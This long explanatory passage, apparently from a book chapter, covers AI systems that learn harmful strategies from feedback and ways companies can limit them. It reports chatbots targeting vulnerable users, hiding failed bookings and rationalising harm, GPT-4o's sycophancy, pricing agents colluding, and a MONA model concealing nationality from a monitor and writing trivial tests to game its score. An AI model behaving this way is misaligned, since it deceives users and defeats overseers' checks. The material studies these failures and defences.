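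- Other users were undecided about a risky activity. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to go ahead.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

Not everyone who seeks help rewards bad advice, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users doing so. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful replies, while it treated the other 98 per cent appropriately. It could also recognise exploitable users by a trait unrelated to gullibility. In a version where half the users were exploitable and differed from the rest only in their favourite colour, the chatbot learned to use the colour. When users' opening messages were identical, it had to work out during the conversation who was exploitable and made more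 mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

Targeting of this kind is hard to notice. If a chatbot harms only 2 per cent of users, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of the harmful ones. The harm also barely changes an average over all users. A lending system that set terms for each borrower could similarly charge its harshest late fees only to a few vulnerable people.

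The team tried two remedies, and both were disappointing. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests of flattery and toxic language, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was. Even without the extra safety data, many of the harmful models had scored about the same as the original on these tests, and when 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the scores did not differ at all.

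As a second remedy, the researchers had another language model remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from claiming false successes to talking users out of booking. The filter rarely caught this, even though the researchers had shown it the failed bookings and told it that concealing errors counted as deception. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

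Williams and colleagues also asked the trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A company that reads such explanations to find out why its system acts that way could easily be misled.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, the booking tool always failed, and the advice setting was designed to reward bad decisions. The results show that feedback training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would do so with real customers. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their attempts to train on longer conversations were too unstable to test this.

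The researchers evaluated each trained chatbot using the version from the training cycle with the highest user ratings, because a company would choose that version. This selection connects the results to the outer loop.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had some 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

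OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. The company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

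OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The results of its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Managers weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable test results and decided to release the model.

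So users' approval influenced this model twice, once as a reward during training and again as a reason to release it. The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it measured much the same thing. If training had made the model better at winning approval by flattery, this would have appeared as an improvement in the test. The lender would repeat the mistake if it trained a system to lower the 12-month default rate and then used the same rate to judge the training.

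Timing mattered as well. In its first statement, quoted in *30th April 2025* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user clicks thumbs-up within seconds, long before finding out whether an impulsive decision was a good one. Like the lender with month 12, OpenAI was judging results before the harm had appeared.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to add a trial stage for volunteers. These changes let human judgement overrule the outer loop. But they rely on managers accepting a vague warning from a few testers over clear figures from thousands of users, which managers declined to do in April.

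The episode is good evidence that a model that steers its users can pass ordinary commercial testing. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, released several changes together, and did not report an experiment that separated their effects.

### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

A company may also change its competitors' behaviour. Suppose two firms each let a learning program set their prices and ask it only to maximise profit. A program can earn more by offering customers a better deal than the rival does. Both programs can also earn more by keeping prices high, but only if neither gains by undercutting the other. This second route depends on influencing the rival's future prices, and it can arise without either firm intending it.

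*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple pricing programs would learn to collude. The table below shows how much two identical firms could gain from collusion, with a unit cost of $1 and 100 potential customers. The figures come from a demand formula that researchers commonly use in these experiments.

| Prices | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B | Customers who buy |
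|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 | 94 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, $1.93 | $33.7 | $33.7 | 73 |
| A undercuts at $1.66 while B stays at $1.93 | $41.2 | $20.0 | 84 |

If the firms competed only once, each would want to undercut the other until both reached $1.47. When they compete repeatedly, firm B can respond to a price cut by firm A. Suppose A undercuts once and both then charge the competitive price for a single period. A earns about $63 over the two periods, compared with about $67 if it had left its price alone, so even this brief price war makes undercutting unprofitable. Economists call this collusion, and it requires no communication between the firms.

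The programs in the experiment used Q-learning, the method that sometimes failed Krueger's second test. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate of how much profit will follow from each price in each situation, where the situation is the prices that both firms charged recently. After each period it revises one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

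Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, which is less than 1, sets how much future profit counts. The last term makes collusion possible, because if price cuts tend to lead to situations with low profits, the estimate for cutting the price falls. The programs also try random prices from time to time, since otherwise they would never discover the alternatives.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The pricing programs began with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate, yet they consistently settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices. The effect weakened with more competitors but remained substantial with three or four. Antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements,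 so it would be hard to apply to firms that had never made one.

These results also qualify Hardt and colleagues' finding that two competing companies can be enough to eliminate performative power. That finding doesn't account for later retaliation by a rival.

### Whether the simulations carry over to real markets

Critics doubt that firms would ever see this behaviour from Q-learning programs, mainly because the programs learn so slowly. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that learning took hundreds of thousands of repetitions, although prices began to rise much earlier. A firm that changed its price once a day would need more than 1,300 years for 500,000 repetitions. One that changed it every minute would need just under a year, but its customers and costs might change in that time. Other researchers have pointed out that a competitor could easily exploit such a program.

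Calvano and colleagues themselves warn that high prices don't prove collusion. They cite an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs with no memory of past moves restricted their output even more than programs with a memory did. Programs without a memory can't punish a rival for past moves, so their high prices may have come from a failure to learn. Calvano's team therefore examined how the programs responded to a price cut, as well as the prices they reached.

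Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, avoided slow learning by using already-trained systems. They gave each of two firms a pricing agent based on GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, the agent received the recent price history and its own notes, then set a price. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. They ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions and looked at the last 50 periods.

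Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions. They were considerably higher when the instructions repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profitability, and in some runs they exceeded the monopoly price. The other set reminded the agent that lower prices usually sell more. This added no knowledge, because agents without the reminder also knew it when the researchers asked them. A manager could easily have written either version without realising that it affected competition.

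The agents' notes gave a clue to the cause. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The agent set higher prices. This is much stronger evidence than the notes alone, though nobody has established what in the model's original training produced the tendency.

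When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not. A merchant could ask the same question, accept the answer and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high.

The finding also holds for a newer model and another type of market. Fish and colleagues obtained similar results with GPT-5.2 in an August 2026 version of their paper. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose quantities of several products instead of prices divided the market between them. But the size of the effect varies a good deal. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the pricing experiment with the cheaper model DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the instructions that stressed profitability, but in only 29 per cent with the other instructions. They exceeded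 the monopoly level in about 5 per cent of the first group of runs and in none of the second.

Garra also tested ways to prevent the high prices. A warning in the instructions lowered them, but not to the competitive level. Charging the agents expected damages for high prices worked better, and adding another active seller worked best. These are preliminary results from one model in a simple market, but as in the chatbot experiments, measures that left the incentive in place were not enough to remove the behaviour.

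Real markets are more complicated than any of these simulations, with changing demand, many products and firms that come and go. Fish and colleagues describe their environment as simple and note that they tested only one length of run. To support the concern that pricing algorithms weaken competition, they cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) and research on online retail. They also cite a finding that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Such data are hard to interpret because a program that simply estimated demand better could also raise markups, and firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works. The market studies therefore can't identify the mechanism as confidently as the simulations can, though the simulated conditions may be rare.

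It would be risky for a lender whose system sets interest rates to wait for the dispute to end. The usual test runs the system against records of competitors' past rates. Those rates can't change in response to the system's, so the test cannot show whether the system would learn to keep rates high alongside a rival that reacts to it.

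## Limits on what the system is rewarded for

A company can forbid particular acts, such as setting first-year instalments below a floor. But it can forbid only acts that someone has thought of, and a system rewarded for results it gets in an unintended way may find another act that works the same way. If the lender bans harsh late fees, the system might send threatening reminders that are just as effective at pushing borrowers to pay the lender before their landlords. The lender can instead change the reward, the number that training or selection is meant to raise, so that repayments gained this way do not increase it. The lender then needs to know which effect it wants to exclude, but it does not have to list every act that could produce that effect.

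### Drawing the routes to the reward

A causal influence diagram shows these routes as arrows from causes to effects. It marks which variables the system decides and which ones supply its reward. The lender's diagram might include these paths:

- instalment size → money the borrower has left → payments to the lender → 12-month default rate
- late fee → whether the borrower pays the rent → money left for the loan → payments to the lender → 12-month default rate
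- first-year instalments → month of default → 12-month default rate
- wording of the monthly report → default rate that managers see → their rating of the system

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive as a reason to influence a variable because doing so leads to more reward. Their thought experiment starts with a decision rule that earns the highest possible reward. It then changes one variable to the value it would have had under some other decision, leaving the original decision's other effects in place. The incentive exists if this would change the expected reward for every such rule.

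They prove that a diagram is enough to rule such incentives out. A system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. A borrower's past income affects repayment, but the system cannot change it, so no path leads there from the decision. The decision may affect landlords' deposits, which may rise if many tenants fall behind, but if deposits don't affect the lender's default rate, no path leads from them to the reward. The system then has no incentive to raise deposits, although it may still raise them as a side effect.

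The easiest step is to stop the system from gaining reward through the monthly report. The lender can calculate the default rate directly from its payment records and prevent the system from editing them. The system would then get no reward for leaving rescheduled loans out of the report, and nobody would have to list every way a report could mislead. This works only if managers stop rating the system by its own report.

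A lender can't stop a borrower's rent from affecting the money left for the loan, so it has to change how it calculates the reward. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar change for a system that recommends posts. If the company rewards actual clicks, the system may gain by making users more emotional, because their clicks are then easier to predict. The company could instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system would still be rewarded for showing people what they like, but not for changing what they like. The incentive to change users' preferences would return if the separate model learned from people whom earlier posts had already influenced.

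The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws them must already know what causes what. A lender that didn't know some borrowers skip the rent would leave that path out of its diagram and wrongly conclude that its system had no incentive to use it.

### Scoring the system as if people had not changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. They call part of a system's environment delicate if it is hard to say which values deserve a reward and easy for deliberate action to do harm. Political beliefs are one example. A household's choice of which bills to pay first is another plausible one, since a lender has no good way to rank such choices but can easily distort them. For the lender, the method has three steps:

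1. Name the delicate variable, here whether the borrower pays the rent.
2. Choose a default action, such as offering the old standard contract, and work out whether each borrower would have paid the rent under it.
3. Score the system's actual terms by the defaults that would follow if borrowers had treated the rent exactly as they would under the default action.

The system chooses the action a that maximises expected reward with the delicate variable Z fixed at Z(ā), the value Z would have had under the default action ā. Ordinary training would use Z(a), the value that the system's own action produces.

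Suppose 600 of the month's 10,000 borrowers would default within 12 months on the standard contract. A harsh late fee prevents 200 of these defaults and causes 100 others, so 500 borrowers default. But suppose the 200 avoid default only by skipping the rent. The new score still counts them as defaults, because they would have defaulted if they had kept paying rent, and its total is 700. Compared with the standard contract, the fee lowers the default rate from 6% to 5% on the ordinary measure but raises it from 6% to 7% on the new one. The system therefore scores worse if it chooses the fee, and the lender doesn't have to forbid it.

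In the paper's example, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing by itself but clears the short path. An ordinary agent does this and then takes the short path, earning 10 points. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate every score as if the person were still on the path, the short path is always worth 0, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1 point.

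A penalty for barging would work just as well in such a simple world. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt intend their method for cases where nobody can write a suitable penalty. Pricing may be one such case. A company could score its pricing program using the future prices that rivals would have set if the program had charged a default price. The program would then gain nothing by teaching a rival to keep prices high.

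### Not aiming to influence people, and not influencing them

Suppose the agent occasionally acts at random and knocks the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short path, because the score now starts from the person's new position. The method removes the reward for pushing the person into the river, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid doing so by accident.

Krueger and colleagues point out that giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences is different from giving it an incentive to preserve them. This can be an advantage, because people change their minds for good reasons and a company shouldn't reward its system for preventing that.

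The method is safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to do it much harm. Rent payments may not be stable. Suppose the system moves the loan's due date to the day after payday, when borrowers have money in their accounts. The lender approves of this route and continues to reward it. But a borrower whose rent is due a week later may now be unable to pay it, even though the system isn't rewarded for causing missed rent. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give a worse example, in which the posts that a user finds most interesting also radicalise them. They say that a company can show that a variable is unstable by finding one harmful side effect, but that proving stability is hard.

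They tested the method on Krueger's simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as fair to win. They corrected the scores that the outer loop used to choose among recommenders. Over 100 runs, readers' interests drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. But the drift did not stop, because even random recommendations change readers' interests in this simulation.

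Measurement is also a problem. A borrower's bank balance after the first instalment affects the next loan payment, which should count towards the score, and the next rent payment, which should not. The calculation therefore needs two balances for the same borrower at the same moment, one under the system's terms and one under the standard contract. A holdout group can show what happens under either contract, but no borrower can be observed under both. For effects that take more than one step, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that experiments cannot identify the quantities their method needs.

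In a simulation, a programmer can run the same imaginary borrower twice with the same luck. A lender that used one would be relying on its model of borrowers, including how they treat their landlords. The lender may know much less about that than about how they treat the lender.

### Shorter horizons and swapped environments

A simpler approach is to reward only the immediate result of each action. A system trained this way should gain nothing by creating later opportunities, but Krueger's tests showed that some training methods still lead systems to find delayed benefits. If a lender rewards the first month's payment, a $50 instalment also looks even better than it does on the 12-month figure. A shorter horizon can reduce the incentive to invest in future advantages but make the measure a worse substitute for the target outcome.

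Krueger and colleagues designed context swapping to stop an outer loop from rewarding such investments. Several learners train at the same time in separate copies of the environment, and after every step each learner moves to another copy in a fixed rotation. A learner that makes its environment easier to predict leaves before it can benefit, and the next learner benefits instead. With enough learners, the outer loop compares them before any returns to a copy it has changed.

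In the two small tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with selection after every step, where up to 20 per cent of actions still served the delayed goal. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt argue that swapping works less well in longer tasks, such as the simulated news site, because the copies diverge and stop being a fair comparison. When they repeated the news-site test, swapping slowed learning at first and so reduced the drift in readers' interests. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up larger than it was without swapping.

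A lender could rotate versions of its model among regions every month. This might remove the benefit to a version of driving unpredictable applicants out of its region, since the next version would get the more predictable applicants who remain. It would not remove the benefit of postponing defaults, because the lender credits each loan to the version that approved it, even after that version moves to another region.

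### Penalties for changing people

The lender could also measure how much its system changes people and subtract a penalty for those changes from the system's score. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this approach with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They fitted a model to records of what users saw and chose, then used it to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before deployment.

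To decide which changes to penalise, they needed examples of harmless ones. They used two: no change from a user's initial preferences, and the change that would occur if the recommendations were random, which they called natural. The penalised recommenders had to choose items that users would value under their current preferences and under both of these alternatives. The table shows the results when the researchers trained and scored the recommenders with full knowledge of the simulated users. (Rounding accounts for small differences in the sums.)

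| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender with no penalty produced the most engagement (first column), but users would have disliked its choices if their preferences had developed naturally. The short-sighted one pushed preferences in the same direction, though less far. The penalty corrected most of this in the long-term recommender, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it without outside pressure.

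A real company would not have full knowledge of its users, so the team repeated the exercise with its fitted model. Training against that model still produced a well-behaved recommender, with a true sum of 15.52. The model overrated the unpenalised long-term recommender, estimating its sum at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked it below the penalised one. The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they assumed that they knew how preferences lead to choices. The results therefore show that the penalty can work, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work on real people.

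Unlike path-specific scoring, a penalty also covers side effects. The lender could compare rent arrears among borrowers on the system's terms with arrears in the holdout group on the standard contract, and lower the system's score for any increase. This would account for cases like the borrower who runs short after the payday change. But the lender would have to get data on rent and decide how many missed rent payments outweigh one prevented default, the kind of judgement path-specific scoring tries to avoid.

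A penalty can also discourage good changes. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys research on people who adapt to an algorithm's criteria. A student who studies harder to gain admission becomes a better candidate, but an applicant who opens extra credit cards to raise a credit score does not become more creditworthy. A lender that penalised its system for every change in applicants' behaviour would discourage it from rewarding people who pay off their debts. To exempt such improvements, the lender has to know which facts about an applicant cause repayment and which are only correlated with it.

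### Approval before the results are in

A short horizon discourages scheming but also discourages useful planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the planning by taking it from a human or another overseer. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

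reward now + expected rewards later,

whereas MONA maximises

reward now + approval.

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be, and the overseer must give it without seeing the action's results. A plan that works for reasons nobody can foresee gets no approval, so training does not reward its early steps.

In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read an invented loan application and rewrote it without the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A second model monitored that text and penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

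With ordinary training, the model soon scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model conveyed nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described a $5,000 loan as relatively small. When the researchers changed the teacher's nationality to English, it wrote that the narrow margin needed careful consideration. Swapping nationalities in other applications sharply reduced the model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on them. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and swapping nationalities made no difference to it.

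In another experiment, the model wrote tests for software and then wrote the software, earning points for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured score was high. Its programs did worse than the MONA model's on good tests that the researchers had withheld, even though the MONA model had the lower measured score. Both models received the same rewards for each step and differed only in how far ahead they were trained to maximize reward.

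The method works only if approval isn't based on results. In a variation of the loan experiment, the MONA researchers passed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and based approval on whether the copy decided correctly. The model again learned to slip nationality into the text. Similarly, if a credit officer approved loan terms by looking up the 12-month results of similar terms, the system would again be rewarded for postponing defaults.

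MONA also does not stop a system from earning an undeserved reward with a single action, such as setting a low first-year instalment. The lender would have to rely on a credit officer to notice that payments rise to $367 in the second year and refuse approval. If the officer is careless, or if the system learns to present the schedule attractively, training will reinforce that action.

MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. The MONA researchers say their method would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. A lender using MONA might similarly miss an odd-looking repayment schedule that suits seasonal workers. In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended trying better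 monitoring first, except where a company could not tolerate even rare hidden failures.

### A second measure

In the software experiment, the researchers found the problem only because they had kept the good tests out of training. A company can protect itself similarly by judging its system on a second measure that it does not use in training and that the system cannot tamper with. The lender could use its losses at month 36, a year after the final instalment is due, when it has probably recovered most of what it ever will.

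Suppose the system sets $50 instalments for the first year, and this delays 400 of the 600 defaults until month 13. The 12-month default rate falls from 6 to 2 per cent. Under equal instalments, a borrower who defaults after six payments still owes $3,750, so 600 such defaults cost the lender $2.25 million if it recovers nothing. Under the low instalments, 200 borrowers default after six payments owing $4,700 each, and 400 default in month 13 owing $4,400 each. The lender then loses $2.7 million, which is 20 per cent more, even though the 12-month default rate has improved.

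Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why a strong reward on one measure can harm whatever it leaves out. Their model describes an employee with more than one task. A loan officer, for example, might divide time between preventing defaults in the first year, which the employer measures, and checking that borrowers can afford the second year, which it doesn't. An hour on either task is equally tiring. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, only time spent on that task raises the officer's pay, so the officer neglects the second year. Without a bonus, an officer who is willing to do some work for a salary has no reason to favour either task. An employer that needs both may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage, even if it has a good measure of one task and its staff respond strongly to bonuses.

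The analogy with a learning system is imperfect. A system does not get tired, but each borrower receives only one set of terms, and the terms that minimise defaults by month 12 may not be the ones that minimise losses over the whole loan. A system also learns nothing without a reward, so the lender has no exact equivalent of a fixed wage. The lender can come closer by optimising less hard, for example by trying fewer versions and keeping them all near the standard contract.

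The 36-month losses are closer to what the lender wants, but there is a reason to keep them out of training. Training on a check can teach a system to pass the check without behaving better. The MONA paper gives the example of an agent that earns money by emailing malicious software. A scanner might catch it at first, but an agent trained to avoid the scanner could learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognises it. The paper compares this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Its loan experiment is only partial evidence for this, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. The experiment does show that a monitor can give a clean report while the behaviour it is supposed to detect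 is present.

A measure can lose its independence even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a version that postpones defaults has a 10 per cent chance of passing the 36-month test by luck. If managers test 20 such versions and release any that pass, at least one has an 88 per cent chance of getting through. The managers' testing has become an outer loop that selects for the second measure. Retesting the winner on new borrowers would expose a lucky pass, but not one that came from a real weakness in the measure.

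The system may also be able to influence the second measure directly. If it decides which late loans to reschedule, it can move losses beyond month 36, as it moved defaults beyond month 12. Two measures can also share a fault, as OpenAI's training signal and A/B test did for GPT-4o. If the payment records list rescheduled loans as healthy, both of the lender's figures will be too low.

Managers who don't want to wait 36 months may ask for a forecast based on the first year's payments. If the forecasting model was trained on loans with equal instalments, it will treat twelve $50 payments in a row as a sign of a reliable borrower. The forecast will then miss the same problems as the 12-month figure, even though it is labelled as the second measure.

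To protect the measure, the lender can use it sparingly, halting a release and looking for the cause instead of ranking versions by it every month. It still has to act on the measure sometimes, because a figure that affects no decision is useless. The result also comes two years later than the 12-month figure.

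## Limits on what the system may do

The lender can learn from 36-month losses that a version of its system postpones defaults, but only after it has made the loans. An action limit prevents the system from offering such loans. It restricts what the system may do, how much and how fast, and something other than the learned model enforces it. For example, a short program between the model and the payment system could check every contract before the lender pays out any money.

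This program only compares numbers, such as the instalments in the contract or the count of loans that day, with limits set by a manager. The formula for performative power showed that forbidding an action can never increase that power, even if no one understands the model.

### Types of limit

The lender could combine several limits:

| Limit | Example | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | First-year instalments may not be lower than later ones | Harsh terms of another kind, such as late fees |
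| Volume or spending cap | At most 400 loans a day | 400 bad loans |
| Rate limit | At most 2 loans a minute | A slow fault that lasts for weeks |
| Access rights | The system can read payment records but not change them | Misleading use of accurate records |
| Automatic stop | Lending halts if the system approves more than 60 of the last 100 applicants | A fault that approves the wrong people at the usual rate |

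The rule about instalments blocks a route that the lender already knows about. The cap, the rate limit and the automatic stop also limit the damage from faults that nobody has foreseen, because they depend on the number of loans, whatever the reason for them.

### How much a fault can cost

A simple formula gives the most that a company can lose before someone or something stops the system:

worst loss before a stop = actions per minute × size of each action × minutes until stopped

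Suppose a fault makes the lender's system start approving applications it had rejected and paying out 20 loans a minute. If staff take three hours to stop it, the lender will have made 3,600 loans of $5,000 and put $18 million at risk. A cap of 400 loans a day would stop the payments within 20 minutes and limit the amount at risk to $2 million. The lender makes about 333 loans on an average day, so the cap would seldom interfere with ordinary business.

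The formula gives a ceiling, and the actual loss may be much smaller. If the rejected applicants defaulted at the 10 per cent rate that the holdout group suggested, 360 of the 3,600 would default, and the lender would lose at most $1.8 million. But if the fault caused loans to go to fraudsters, the lender could lose nearly all of the $18 million. The lender should base the cap on the ceiling because it can't know in advance which kind of fault it will have.

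The lender also needs a cap in dollars, because a fault that increased each loan from $5,000 to $50,000 would let the system lend $20 million without exceeding 400 loans. Reaching a cap should halt lending until someone has looked for the cause. If the cap reset at midnight instead, a fault that began on Friday evening could use up to four days' allowances, or $8 million, before staff returned on Monday morning.

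### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Action limits are most developed in securities trading, because an automated system there can lose money extremely quickly. The best-documented failure involved ordinary software, not a learning system, but it tested the same kinds of limit. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

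Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In July 2012 it installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of them. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the order. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop, and nobody had tested the function since.

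On 1 August, 212 customer orders set off the old function. It sent orders continuously for about 45 minutes and made more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million. Its trades also moved prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent.

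Knight did have limits, but none of them stopped the orders:

- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected this limit to the software that sent orders. At the average pace of that morning, the position would have passed $2 million in under a second. If trading had stopped there and Knight had lost the same share of its position, the loss would have been about $140,000.
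- Another control restricted the price of each order to within 9.5 per cent of the market price. It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212. Even for other orders, it checked the price of each one and took no account of how many there were.
- A monitoring screen showed positions after the trades had taken place. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. But the screen did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

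In the hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function on those servers too.

Knight had reviewed its controls only the year before. According to the SEC, the staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. They would have had to consider this if they had used the formula, since it starts with how fast a system could act in the worst case. Knight also lost almost $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market, but it fixed only that fault and did not carry out a wider review.

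### Legal limits on automated trading

Knight was already subject to the US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. The rule requires a broker to limit its total financial exposure and block orders that would exceed the limit. The broker must also block orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, checked both individually and over a short period, or because they duplicate other orders. Every year the broker must review these controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

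Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) said was the first enforcement action under the rule. The payment was less than 3 per cent of what the fault had cost the company.

The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, which took effect in January 2018, are more specific about the tools. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends to a market. It also requires a kill function, which lets the firm immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders.

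Both sets of rules require a check at a point that every order must go through to reach the market. A lender's payment system has a similar point. But trading rules mainly guard against orders that are too large, too numerous or badly priced, and a loan can be harmful even when its size and price look normal. The lender therefore also has to restrict the situations in which it uses the system and the kinds of decision the system can make.

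### Envelopment at the Danish Business Authority

In *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021) studied how a government agency limited the effects of models that its staff could not explain. The term envelopment comes from robotics, where a robot's work envelope is the space its arm can reach. Factories mark this space on the floor and keep people out of it, so the robot does not need to recognise them. Similarly, a company can safely use a model with limited abilities if it keeps the model out of difficult situations.

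The researchers used five types of envelope that Robbins had proposed in 2020. Applied to the lender, they would restrict:

- the situations in which it uses the system, for example only personal loans of up to $10,000;
- the records from which it trains the model;
- the information the model receives about each applicant, such as payroll data from employers but not social-media posts;
- the decisions the system can make, such as approving, rejecting or referring an applicant, with a choice of three standard contracts;
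- the purposes for which staff may use it, so that a model for approving loans does not also choose which late payers to pursue.

The Danish Business Authority keeps the country's company register and receives about 292,000 annual statements a year. It built learning systems to check registrations and statements for mistakes and signs of fraud, among other tasks. As a public body, it had to be able to justify its decisions, but the more accurate models tended to be ones nobody could explain.

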